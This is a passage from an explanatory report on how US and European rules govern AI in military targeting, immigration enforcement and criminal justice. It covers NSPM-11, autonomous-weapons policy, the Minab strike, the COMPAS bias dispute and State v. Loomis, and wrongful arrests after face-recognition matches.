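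President Trump's NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026, which also ended the framework. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says NSM-25 burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". NSPM-11 has a shorter list of forbidden purposes: censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. EPIC, a privacy group, objects that NSPM-11 gives agencies little idea of how to protect people's rights in practice. The ban on unlawful surveillance adds little by itself, because such surveillance was already illegal.

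Klare's view that the June directives were a sign of caution is easier to defend for frontier models than for the military's own use of AI. NSPM-11 orders tests and requires AI to be controllable, but it also removed the detailed limits before anyone had published new ones. It gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to write a policy for AI in national security systems, and directed them to "maximize consistency" with the civil rules "to the extent appropriate".

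Weapons have an older set of rules. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) applies to weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, and to some less autonomous ones. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains that people can exercise this judgment by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon, without having to control it directly.

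Under a Pentagon directive, a new autonomous weapon normally needs approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces receive it. Some defensive weapons are exempt, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having a policy, but considered it inadequate to address the ethical and legal risks.

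NSPM-11 also ordered the Pentagon to update this directive by 3 September. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, thought the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth to warn of the dangers of rushing the revision. He asked how the Pentagon would prevent attacks on its own troops. Office of Senator Gallego (2026) also lists a question about protecting civilians in countries that host American forces.

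The position in early December 2026 was as follows:

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| M-24-10 | Civil use | Replaced in April 2025 |
| M-25-21 | Civil use | In force |
| M-26-04 | Buying language models | In force until December 2027 |
| NSM-25 and its framework | National security use | Rescinded in June 2026 |
| NSPM-11 | National security use | In force |
| New policy for national security systems | National security use | Due in September 2026; no known public version |
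| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous weapons | 2023 version is the latest known public one; update due in September 2026 |

The Pentagon may have finished the missing documents without publishing them. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex, so some of the rules will stay secret in any case.

Congress may put part of the policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate committee's draft of the next defence act would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" by statute, so a defence secretary could no longer remove the requirement without Congress. *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026) reports that Congress was still considering safeguards in late October, while Hegseth was trying to speed up the adoption of drones and AI.

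The two tracks compare as follows:

| | Civil use | National security use |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides how to treat a system | Agency officials and the chief AI officer | Senior Pentagon officials for autonomous weapons; agency heads for most other AI |
| Who answers for the risk | The official who signs the impact assessment | Commanders and agency heads |
| Who can waive the rules | The chief AI officer | The deputy defence secretary, for reviews of autonomous weapons |
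| What the public sees | Yearly inventories and summaries of waivers | The main directives, but not the reviews of particular weapons |
| Who can appeal | People affected by a decision, "when appropriate" | Nobody, under either directive |

A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Congress can learn more than the public. A measure in AGORA's archive requires that the defence committees be told about a waiver within 30 days, including the reason for it and how long it should last.

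### What the inventories show

The civil inventories at least offer some view of how agencies apply their rules. Briefly's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed 238 uses of AI for 2025. Of these, 86 were for law enforcement, and DHS labelled 35 of those as high-impact.

The Justice Department listed 315 uses of AI, of which 188 were active, according to MeriTalk. Brookings analysed the inventories separately and found that 170 of the department's uses supported law enforcement. The FBI, which is part of the department, had 50 uses, including 27 for law enforcement, nine of which it labelled high-impact. Other parts of the department also had high-impact uses, including a Palantir tool that FedScoop describes as a way to combine and analyse case information.

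About 41% of DHS's law enforcement uses and a third of the FBI's had the label. A face match that an investigator confirms with independent evidence may not be a principal basis for an arrest, which may explain why the shares may seem low for tools that help decide whom to investigate or detain. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher, called the definition "a pretty high definitional bar" in FedScoop's report on the DHS inventory.

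It is unclear how many of these high-impact uses have waivers. Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver or state that they have none, but a use can also have unfinished risk steps without having a waiver. This was the case at the FBI in January 2026, when FedScoop reported that none of its high-impact uses had completed the required steps, although all were already in use. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that other parts of the Justice Department had not finished their assessments either. The deadline was more than two months away, so they were not yet breaking the rules.

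DHS later reclassified a few of its AI uses as "presumed high-impact but determined not". One was a mobile identity tool for travellers. FedScoop reports that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the DHS agency responsible for the tool, gave no justification for the change. The tool may well be low-risk, but nobody outside CBP can check that without knowing why it was reclassified.

Some entries give little detail. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the Justice Department described the output of one FBI tool only as "text". The inventories also go out of date quickly. FedScoop (2026) reports that in August the FBI's chief AI officer, Katie Noyes, told a conference that the bureau had 139 approved uses, nearly three times the number in its January inventory. Some of the difference could come from what each figure counts, since an approved use may not have started.

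The Department of Veterans Affairs listed 174 high-impact uses, more than any other agency. Many of its tools are medical, so a high count does not mean that a department is careless or its work especially coercive. It could also mean that officials apply the label more readily.

### Immigration enforcement

Immigration enforcement is difficult to classify as either national security or civil government. Presidents often describe the border as a matter of national security, and DHS has intelligence offices. But immigration agents stop, question and detain individuals, much as the police do. M-25-21 treats AI used in immigration enforcement as civil unless it is part of a national security system, and the memo's list of presumed high-impact uses includes face recognition by law enforcement and risk assessments of foreign nationals.

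Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that CBP and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use face recognition extensively. One of their tools is Mobile Fortify, a phone app that lets an agent photograph someone in the street and search government records for a matching face. According to an internal DHS document that the news site 404 Media published in 2025, people cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years.

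DHS labelled Mobile Fortify high-impact, but in January 2026 ICE was already using it without having finished the impact assessment or identified the app's possible effects on people. Under the memorandum, agencies should complete the assessment before they start using a high-impact system. ICE had a partial excuse because the transition period ran until April, but this also meant that agents could scan people for months before anyone had finished assessing the risks.

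Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, told 404 Media that ICE officials regarded a match from the face-recognition app as "definitive". He said they had told his committee that an agent could ignore a birth certificate if the app identified a person as a foreigner. If agents do this, the app is a principal basis for their decisions, and an error could lead them to detain a citizen. Police forces have already made wrongful arrests after false face matches.

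The right to an appeal offers limited help to someone agents detain after a mistaken match. A person whose benefits stop can challenge the decision from home, but a detained person needs the correction within minutes, and M-25-21 requires only a "timely" human review. The agent who made the stop is also the first human to review the match.

The rescinded national security framework was stricter than M-25-21 on one point. It barred AI from making the final decision on a person's immigration status, while M-25-21 allows AI in such decisions if the agency follows the steps required for high-impact uses.

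### Exemptions and police rules in Europe

The EU's AI Act exempts military, defence and national security systems only if governments use them exclusively for those purposes. If a police force uses an army's image-recognition software for ordinary investigations, the act covers that use. American rules depend on whether the AI is part of a national security system, a classification that depends more on the computer system than on the purpose of each use.

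Member states decide what their national security requires, but they cannot escape EU law just by saying that a measure protects national security. The EU's highest court held this in 2020, in cases about telephone and internet data. A country that used the exemption for routine policing could face a similar challenge.

The act's limits on police AI are stricter than anything in M-25-21. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned software that uses only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It also bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras.

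Police may not use live face recognition in public places except to look for certain missing people and victims, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes. Each country has to pass a law before its police can use these exceptions. A court or an independent authority must approve each use, although in an emergency the police can begin first and request approval within 24 hours. In the United States, M-25-21 leaves the decision to the agency that wants to use the technology.

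The European ban may not cover an app like Mobile Fortify. The ban applies to identifying people at a distance without their active involvement, and an officer who stops someone and photographs their face may not be doing that. Other European laws on personal data and policing would still apply.

Many other police and immigration systems count as "high-risk" under the act, which brings duties on testing, data quality and human oversight. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member governments provisionally agreed on 2 December 2027. European police already face bans on a few practices, but the duties that most resemble those in M-25-21 come later than the American ones. Police and immigration authorities will register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that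 is closed to the public, so Americans may learn more from their own government's inventories, though these are vague.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Britain, the EU and the United States were among the first to sign. The treaty does not cover national defence. Governments also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities still respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions.

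### The arguments for and against separate rules

Secrecy is the easiest difference to justify. An enemy could use a public inventory of targeting software to learn what the software detects and how to deceive it. The need for speed is another reason for different rules. A crew defending a ship from missiles has seconds to respond and cannot wait for an independent review, though the navy can test the defence system years in advance.

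The Trump administration puts more weight on rivals. NSPM-11 says that earlier presidents slowed the adoption of AI while competitors used it with "little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". Supporters of separate rules can add that the armed forces must already follow the law of war, which forbids attacks on civilians and requires commanders to take feasible precautions to check that a target is military. A benefits agency has no equivalent body of law for its fraud software beyond ordinary administrative and civil rights law.

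Critics answer that the people at risk have fewer ways to protect themselves. A foreign civilian cannot vote, will rarely get a hearing in an American court and does not appear in any inventory. If officials keep both a system and its mistakes secret, few outsiders can tell whether the law of war is working. Concern about weak safeguards extends to Americans too. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called for hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI would leave Americans exposed.

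Most of the arguments for separate rules support less publicity or faster approval in the field, but not less testing, since an army also loses if its software fails. The administration seems to accept part of this, because NSPM-11 requires tests and, where appropriate, compliance with the civil rules. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, titled his Council on Foreign Relations commentary "Trump's National Security Memo on AI Is All About Trust". Commanders need a reason to trust AI before they will rely on it, and testing can provide one.

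The most serious practical problem is deciding which software the weapons rules should cover. Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover software that only recommends targets to people. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that the Pentagon treat the whole chain of software, from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. Just Security, a law and policy journal, published a more modest proposal to tighten the directive's definitions, because officials and commentators often confuse different degrees of autonomy.

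### The Minab strike

The strike on the school in Minab took place while NSM-25 was still formally in force. Newsweek reported in November that Palantir's Maven system had helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. That averages about one every 86 seconds, although many teams were working at once and had probably prepared much of the target list in advance.

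AI's role in the strike is still disputed. Press reports blame overreliance on AI as well as the outdated records, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

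Speed is a poor excuse for the reported error, because American analysts had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and the military had more than six years to correct its records. But speed may explain why nobody caught the mistake on the day. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not guarantee control when AI leaves less time to intervene.

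The law of war already required the armed forces to check the target. If the press accounts are right, the rule was adequate but the check failed. This supports the view that existing law is enough, but it also shows why a legal duty needs working procedures, such as a link between the database that held the warning and the one that held the targets.

Directive 3000.09 would probably have made no difference. A person approved the target, according to Amodei, and the directive does not cover software that recommends targets. The rescinded framework was more relevant because it forbade using AI to estimate civilian casualties without rigorous testing and trained oversight, but there is no public evidence that AI made such an estimate for Minab. It is also unclear how seriously the Pentagon still took the framework, since Trump had ordered a review of Biden's AI policies more than a year earlier.

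M-25-21 might have helped in some ways. An impact assessment must examine the quality of a system's data, and training could have taught staff that Maven would not necessarily flag an old record. But an assessment of thousands of records can easily miss one school, and an appeal would not have helped the children. The FBI and ICE also used high-impact systems before they had finished the assessments. Extending the civil rules to the military would do little good if commanders did the same.

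After the strike, a civil approach could have helped most through public disclosure. The Pentagon could publish how an outdated record reached the target list without revealing how Maven works, and other commanders and allied governments could then look for the same fault.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about who may set limits when public rules are general or secret. In 2025 Anthropic had agreed to a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, and that the law did not yet account for what AI could do for surveillance.

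Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either use. They objected to a company having a say in lawful military decisions. On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a measure designed to keep out suppliers that an enemy might exploit. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation.

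The need to keep military systems available is a strong argument for the Pentagon's position. A commander cannot plan around software that its maker might switch off during a battle, and voters do not choose the executives of AI companies. But agreeing to limits before signing a contract is different from letting a company shut the software off later. The Pentagon could prevent sudden shutdowns and still accept limits in advance, or buy from another company if it found them too strict.

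NSPM-11 gave the government more power in such disputes. It tells agency heads to end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" against its policies. According to a legal alert on Mondaq, this is aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Civil agencies can also be affected. Trump's February order covered them even though the dispute was over military and intelligence uses.

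Small majorities of the security professionals in IST's survey, which began two months after the dispute came to a head, would have ruled out uses similar to those the two restrictions covered. The NOTUS article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a fierce argument in Washington over whether the government has the right safeguards for using AI in bombing. Unlike a contract with one company, a statute would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model. The Senate committee's draft would set such a rule on human judgement over weapons, and Senator Schiff's bill would also cover surveillance.

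## Bias and due process in criminal justice

An American criminal defendant has a lawyer, a hearing and usually a right of appeal, protections that a foreign civilian misclassified by military software lacks. Judges therefore had to rule on secret commercial software about ten years before the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Police leaders mostly took up the subject after lawsuits. In at least one state, legislators took it up partly because an industry that stood to lose business asked them to.

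### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that scores people from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe, designed it to help prison and probation staff choose treatment and supervision. Courts later began using the scores in bail and sentencing decisions.

As attorney general under President Obama, Eric Holder feared that risk scores might "exacerbate unwarranted and unjust disparities", and he asked the US Sentencing Commission to study them for bias. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the commission was not doing such a study in 2016, so the non-profit news organisation did its own.

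ProPublica's reporters used a public records request to obtain the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, which used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. They then searched court records for new charges within two years. They compared error rates for 7,214 people, treating a medium or high score (5 or more) as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
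|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| People who did not reoffend but had a flag | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders without a flag | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica's reporters emphasised the last two rows, which show that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been flagged, while white reoffenders were much more likely than Black reoffenders to have received a low score. Northpointe replied that its test was unbiased because it predicted equally well for both groups. ProPublica agreed that about 60% of flagged people reoffended, regardless of race.

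The two sides used the same data to answer different questions. A defendant who does not intend to reoffend cares about his chance of being flagged anyway. A judge, who sees only the flag, wants to know how often flagged people reoffend.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used the same data and found that the gap in errors remains at a stricter cutoff, which matters because some critics thought a medium score should not count as a flag. COMPAS was also not very accurate for anyone. Only 20% of the people it flagged as likely to commit a violent crime did so within two years.

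### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova's main result is mathematical. If flags are equally reliable for two groups, but one group reoffends more often, the tool cannot have equal error rates for both unless its predictions are perfect. Three quantities determine the false positive rate, which is the share of people who get a flag among those who do not reoffend:

- p, the share of the group who reoffend;
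- PPV (positive predictive value), the share of flagged people who reoffend;
- TPR (true positive rate), the share of reoffenders who get a flag.

false positive rate = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

In a hypothetical example, two groups have 1,000 people each, and the positive predictive value (PPV) and true positive rate (TPR) are both 0.6 in each group. Half of group A reoffends, compared with 30% of group B.

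| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders with a flag (60%) | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone with a flag, of whom 60% reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

Northpointe could truthfully say that the software's flags are equally reliable in both groups. But a law-abiding member of group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in the other group, so a critic could also truthfully say that the errors fall more heavily on group A.

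Lowering group A's false positive rate to 17% would correct the imbalance, but if flags stayed 60% reliable, the software would flag only 26% of the group's reoffenders instead of 60%. A court could instead accept less reliable flags for group B, but it would then detain more people in that group who pose no danger.

The formula explains most of what happened in Broward County. If white defendants had reoffended as often as Black defendants, with their PPV and TPR unchanged, their false positive rate would have been about 38% instead of 23%. The difference in reoffending rates therefore accounts for around 15 of the 21 points between the two groups. (Starting from the Black defendants' figures gives 17.)

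However, "reoffending" here means a new criminal charge brought by police and prosecutors, which is not the same as a new crime. Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal amounts of drug dealing, but police patrol one of them twice as often. More residents of that neighbourhood will face new charges, so its measured p will be higher. A score could then predict charges equally well in both neighbourhoods and still exaggerate how dangerous people are in the more heavily policed one. The Broward data cannot show how much of the 12-point difference in reoffending is due to uneven policing.

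The effect of these errors also depends on what a court does with a flag. If each flag added 30 days in jail, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about six days more on average than their white counterparts (30 × 0.21). If a flag led to a place on a drug treatment programme, the same imbalance might help them. Chouldechova notes that some agencies use scores mainly to decide who gets help.

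Officials also have to weigh the risk of missing people who will reoffend against the risk of wrongly flagging people who won't. Research she cites put the cost of missing a reoffender at 2.6 to more than 15 times the cost of a wrong flag. A judge who accepts the higher figure will tolerate many wrong flags, and most of the extra ones will fall on the group with more recorded reoffending.

### State v. Loomis

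The Wisconsin Supreme Court cited the Broward findings seven weeks after they came out, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The court was deciding whether a judge may consider COMPAS at sentencing without violating due process.

Prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a risk assessment tool, rated him high risk on all three of its scales: pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". He sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement followed by five years of supervision.

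Loomis made three arguments on appeal:

| Loomis's argument | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| Northpointe keeps its formula secret, so he could not check the score's accuracy | He could check the 21 questions and answers in the report, and offer other evidence against the score |
| The score describes a group of similar offenders, not him | A judge may use it together with other facts about the individual |
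| The score takes sex into account | This makes it more accurate, and he had not proved that the judge relied on his sex |

The court's answer on secrecy is the least convincing. Loomis could correct the report if it listed 12 arrests and he had only 11, but he could not argue that the formula gave arrests too much weight, because he did not know the weight. The state's lawyers seem to have known little more, since the two sides could not agree on how COMPAS uses sex. Wisconsin also had not yet tested the tool on its own population.

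The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the scores but limited their use. They may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely live under supervision. Judges must give independent reasons for a sentence. Any report that contains a score must also warn them that:

- the formula is secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
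- some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody had validated the tool for Wisconsin;
- Northpointe did not develop it for sentencing.

The sentence the court upheld seems inconsistent with the court's own limits, because the trial judge had mentioned the risk tools while ruling out probation. The justices accepted his later statement that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. But a judge defending a sentence has an incentive to say so, and an appeals court has no way to check. The warnings call for caution but don't specify how much, so a judge still cannot know whether to treat a Black defendant's score of 8 as a 6.

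No justice dissented, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. The ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts.

The opinion also shows why many judges wanted these tools. In 2007, a national conference of state chief justices called for sentencing based on research into what reduces reoffending. The alternative to a score was often a judge's intuition, which the Wisconsin court thought a poor basis for serious decisions. These judges saw arbitrary human decisions as a danger to defendants too. Another concern was that imprisoning low-risk people alongside high-risk ones can make the low-risk people more likely to reoffend.

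In 2020, Britain's Court of Appeal ruled that commercial secrecy did not release police from their duty to investigate whether facial recognition software was biased. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had challenged South Wales Police over cameras that compared faces in public places with a watchlist. He won partly because the force had never checked the software for bias by race or sex. The manufacturer would not disclose details of its training data.

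Secrecy worked against the defendant in Wisconsin but against the police in Wales. One reason is that British public bodies have a statutory duty to consider equality, whereas Loomis had not claimed that COMPAS denied him the equal protection of the laws.

### Bail reform and Idaho's transparency law

The argument for using risk scores before trial is that they can replace cash bail, under which a dangerous defendant with savings can go home while a harmless one without savings stays in jail. New Jersey almost entirely stopped using cash bail in 2017 and gave judges a risk score whose factors and weights are public. The number of people in its jails awaiting trial fell by about 44% between the end of 2015 and the end of 2018. The score can't explain the whole decline, because the state changed its bail law at the same time.

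Using simulations based on New York City records, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in 2018 that an algorithm's better predictions alone could cut pretrial jailing by up to 42% without any increase in crime. The estimate assumes that judges follow the algorithm, which they often do not.

Companies that insure bail bonds earn less when fewer people pay bail. In 2019 their trade group, the American Bail Coalition, helped write the first state law on pretrial risk algorithms, in Idaho. Case studies by Jacobson and colleagues describe how the law passed. Representative Chaney, a Republican, sponsored the bill, which originally required tools to be free of bias and open to public inspection.

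Idaho's association of criminal defence lawyers opposed the bill. Mark Manweiler, representing the association, thought algorithmic bias was "a theoretical potential problem", whereas cash bail was already unfair to poor defendants. He feared the bill would block bail reform. One legislator argued that the tools did not consider race or nationality at all.

Chaney and the coalition's director, Jeff Clayton, then began to focus on the problem of secrecy instead. Clayton urged the committee to require transparency whether or not anyone could fix racial bias. The ACLU also described a lawsuit over an algorithm that Idaho had used in its Medicaid programme, and its account interested some legislators who had opposed the bill. The bill narrowly passed the committee. After legislators removed the bias requirement, it passed unanimously.

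Idaho's law has no exception for trade secrets, so a defendant awaiting trial there can inspect the kind of formula that Loomis could not. But the law does not require anyone to prove that the formula is fair.

The bail industry's motives make it harder to infer legislators' concerns from the vote, though they don't make transparency a bad idea. Some legislators may have cared about defendants' rights, others about protecting a local business or keeping cash bail. The amendment also moved the debate away from race and removed a requirement that legislators doubted anyone could carry out. Either change could have won over opponents.

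### Two votes in Colorado

In 2021 Colorado required insurers to test their algorithms for discrimination against protected groups. A year later it restricted face recognition by public bodies. Jacobson and colleagues report that the face recognition law paused new purchases by police and public schools and set up a group to work out permanent rules. The two debates went very differently:

| | Insurance, 2021 | Face recognition, 2022 |
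|---|---|---|
| How supporters described the problem | Mainly racial discrimination | Discrimination as one of several social and ethical problems |
| Witnesses in favour | 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups | Six academics, among others |
| Witnesses against or seeking major changes | 10 insurance associations, two chambers of commerce, two insurance agents | A security industry association and Clearview AI |
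| Vote | Split by party | Democrats and some Republicans in favour |

Some of the Republicans who had argued hardest against the insurance bill voted to restrict face recognition. The way supporters described the problem may have made this easier. In the survey described earlier, Republican legislators were much less worried than Democrats about police AI, and the question mentioned arrests in minority neighbourhoods.

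The organised interests also differed. Insurers, who use the algorithms that the first law covers, opposed it together, but the users of face recognition were divided. A representative of the state's police chiefs supported a pause on purchases until there were clear rules, while the head of a police data-sharing organisation said that the technology could improve public safety under reasonable laws. As a result, Clearview AI, a face recognition company founded in 2017 that had little lobbying experience, defended the product almost alone.

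Including schools probably helped too, because it kept the debate from being only about crime. Jacobson and colleagues call this tactic "subsystem shopping", which means moving a new issue into the policy area that gives it the best chance.

The two bills differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of framing. Two Illinois measures on AI in hiring allow a closer comparison. A 2019 law requiring employers to notify applicants won support from both parties, but a 2021 amendment requiring some employers to report applicants' race lost the support of a group of Republicans. The amendment also created more work for businesses, so race may not be the only reason they objected.

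The evidence is also limited because it covers only laws that passed. Jacobson and colleagues started with 19 AI measures that states enacted between 2019 and 2022, and studied four that imposed regulation. Legislatures considered roughly 150 AI bills in those years. If, for example, they had considered 40 transparency bills and four discrimination bills and passed two of each, someone who looked only at enacted laws would miss that the discrimination bills succeeded ten times as often. The Idaho and Colorado cases show how some bills passed, but not which arguments usually defeat a bill.

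### Wrongful arrests after face matches

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a still from the shop's security video to his driving licence photograph. A security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft in person then picked him out of a set of photographs. Police held him for about 30 hours.

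The photo lineup added little evidence beyond the face recognition match. The software searches for the people who most resemble the image, so an innocent person it selects will usually look like the thief. A witness who sees that person beside five others who look less like the thief is quite likely to choose him.

The same thing happened in 2023 to Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested for carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. After she sued, the city's police chief announced that officers could no longer go straight from a face match to a lineup. A settlement with Williams in June 2024 tightened the rules by barring Detroit police from arresting anyone based on a face match alone, or on a match followed directly by a lineup. The police also agreed to review cases back to 2017 in which they had used face recognition to get an arrest warrant.

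Some states have written similar limits into law. Alabama's 2022 law bans arrests based only on a face match. Maryland's 2024 law also restricts searches to serious crimes. A ban on relying on a match alone might not have protected Williams, because the police also had the contractor's identification. Detroit's rule is better because it specifies which additional evidence does not count.

Courts have dealt with a different part of the problem, which is that defendants may not know enough about a search to challenge it. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a robbery defendant, Francisco Arteaga, details of the software that had identified him, including its error rates. The ruling went further than *Loomis*, but it addressed a different question, because Arteaga was preparing to contest his guilt at trial and Loomis had already pleaded guilty.

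By January 2025, The Washington Post had found at least eight wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches in the United States. The real number is probably higher, because an innocent person who accepts a plea deal, or never learns about the facial recognition search, is unlikely to be counted. In most of the known cases, the defendant had an alibi and found a lawyer or a reporter.

Police leaders answer that face recognition helps them solve far more crimes. New York's police commissioner, James O'Neill, said in 2019 that detectives had made 7,024 face recognition requests in 2018, which led to 998 arrests. Armando Aguilar, an assistant chief in Miami, told the BBC in 2023 that the technology had helped his department solve several murders, and that officers treat a match like a tip from the public.

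These benefits are real, but the figures are too incomplete to weigh them. They count arrests rather than convictions, and detectives might have found some of the 998 people without the software. They also leave out how many innocent people officers questioned after a bad match and then let go. Police departments could record that number fairly easily, which would help both supporters and critics of face recognition.

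### The Justice Department's report

The federal government's most comprehensive advice on these problems is the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024), which covers uses of AI from surveillance to parole. President Biden requested the report in his 2023 executive order on AI. Officials consulted police, civil rights groups, companies and researchers, and delivered it on 3 December 2024, seven weeks before Biden left office. They noted that AI in criminal justice still consisted mainly of conventional statistical methods, such as regression models.

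Much of the department's advice on face recognition concerns conditions that laboratory tests miss. The standards agency NIST has tested more than 350 algorithms for searching databases, mostly with well-lit pictures of people facing the camera, but police often have only a blurred image from a shop camera. The department therefore wanted police forces to test software on the kind of images they use and to keep measuring its errors.

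The risk of a false match also depends on the size of the database. A larger database is more likely to contain the culprit, but it will contain more people who look like him. If software wrongly matches one stranger in every million, a search of 50,000 booking photographs would rarely produce a false match, but a search of ten million driving licences would produce about ten.

The Department of Justice advised that a trained examiner, preferably from outside the investigation, should check every facial recognition result. It said police forces could hide the software's similarity scores so that examiners judge the faces for themselves. It also said officers should treat a match only as a lead and have other evidence before making an arrest. The department noted that one force, apparently Detroit's, does not allow a lineup based on a match alone.

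The Justice Department's advice on risk scores was close to what Loomis had asked for. It recommended avoiding tools whose workings are hidden, telling people when a tool affects them, and letting them challenge the result, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *DOJ Report on AI in Criminal Justice* (2025), a summary the think tank wrote with help from an AI model. The department also acknowledged that a tool can look fair by one measure and biased by another, as COMPAS had.

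The report's standing is now weak. President Trump revoked the order behind it on his first day in office, and in April 2025 his administration replaced the federal AI rules that it relied on. The report never bound state or local police, who make most arrests. The department had hoped to influence them by having federal agencies attach these safeguards to grants for buying face recognition, but later officials would have had to agree. The Council on Criminal Justice still considers the advice useful, because the technical and civil rights problems did not change with the president.

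Other federal policies on face recognition have also become harder to track. The Justice Department adopted an interim policy in December 2023 and was still working on a final one a year later. Under a Homeland Security directive, face recognition should not be the sole basis for civil enforcement actions, such as immigration cases. The department removed the directive from its website soon after 14 February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes from website directive on face recognition and face capture technologies*. The removal does not repeal the directive, but its unclear status makes it hard for an immigrant's lawyer to rely on it. Several parts of the Justice Department still use face recognition, as FedScoop found in the department's latest inventory.

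Some of the work has moved outside the federal government. The Council on Criminal Justice has set up its own task force on AI, chaired by Nathan Hecht, a former chief justice of Texas. Its members include Aguilar, the Miami police leader, and a former civil rights executive at Meta. The presence of a judge from a conservative state and a police chief who uses face recognition suggests that concern about these harms extends beyond civil rights campaigners.

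### Predictive policing, police reports and evidence

Predictive policing software estimates where crime will happen or who is likely to be involved. Supporters want to use it to send a limited number of officers where they can do the most good. But the software learns from earlier police records. If officers patrol one district heavily, they will record more crime there, and the software may send them back. According to the Council on Criminal Justice, many programmes that tried to predict individual offenders had ended by the late 2010s because of doubts about whether they worked and concerns about civil rights.

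American limits on predictive policing have come largely from cities and police forces. Santa Cruz, California, was one of the first cities to try it and banned it in 2020. Los Angeles dropped its main crime-prediction program the same year after long protests over bias, but its police chief cited cost, so ending a program does not always mean that officials accepted the criticism. The European Union, by contrast, bans police in most of its member states from using some forms of individual crime prediction, though Denmark has an opt-out.

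States have moved faster on generative AI. Products such as Axon's Draft One turn the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report, which can save hours of typing. The report may determine what charges a prosecutor brings, and the officer may reread it before testifying. If the software transcribes a suspect's words incorrectly and the officer does not notice, the mistake could end up in sworn testimony. In 2024 prosecutors in King County, which includes Seattle, told police not to submit reports written with such tools.

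Several states responded with laws and court rules in 2025:

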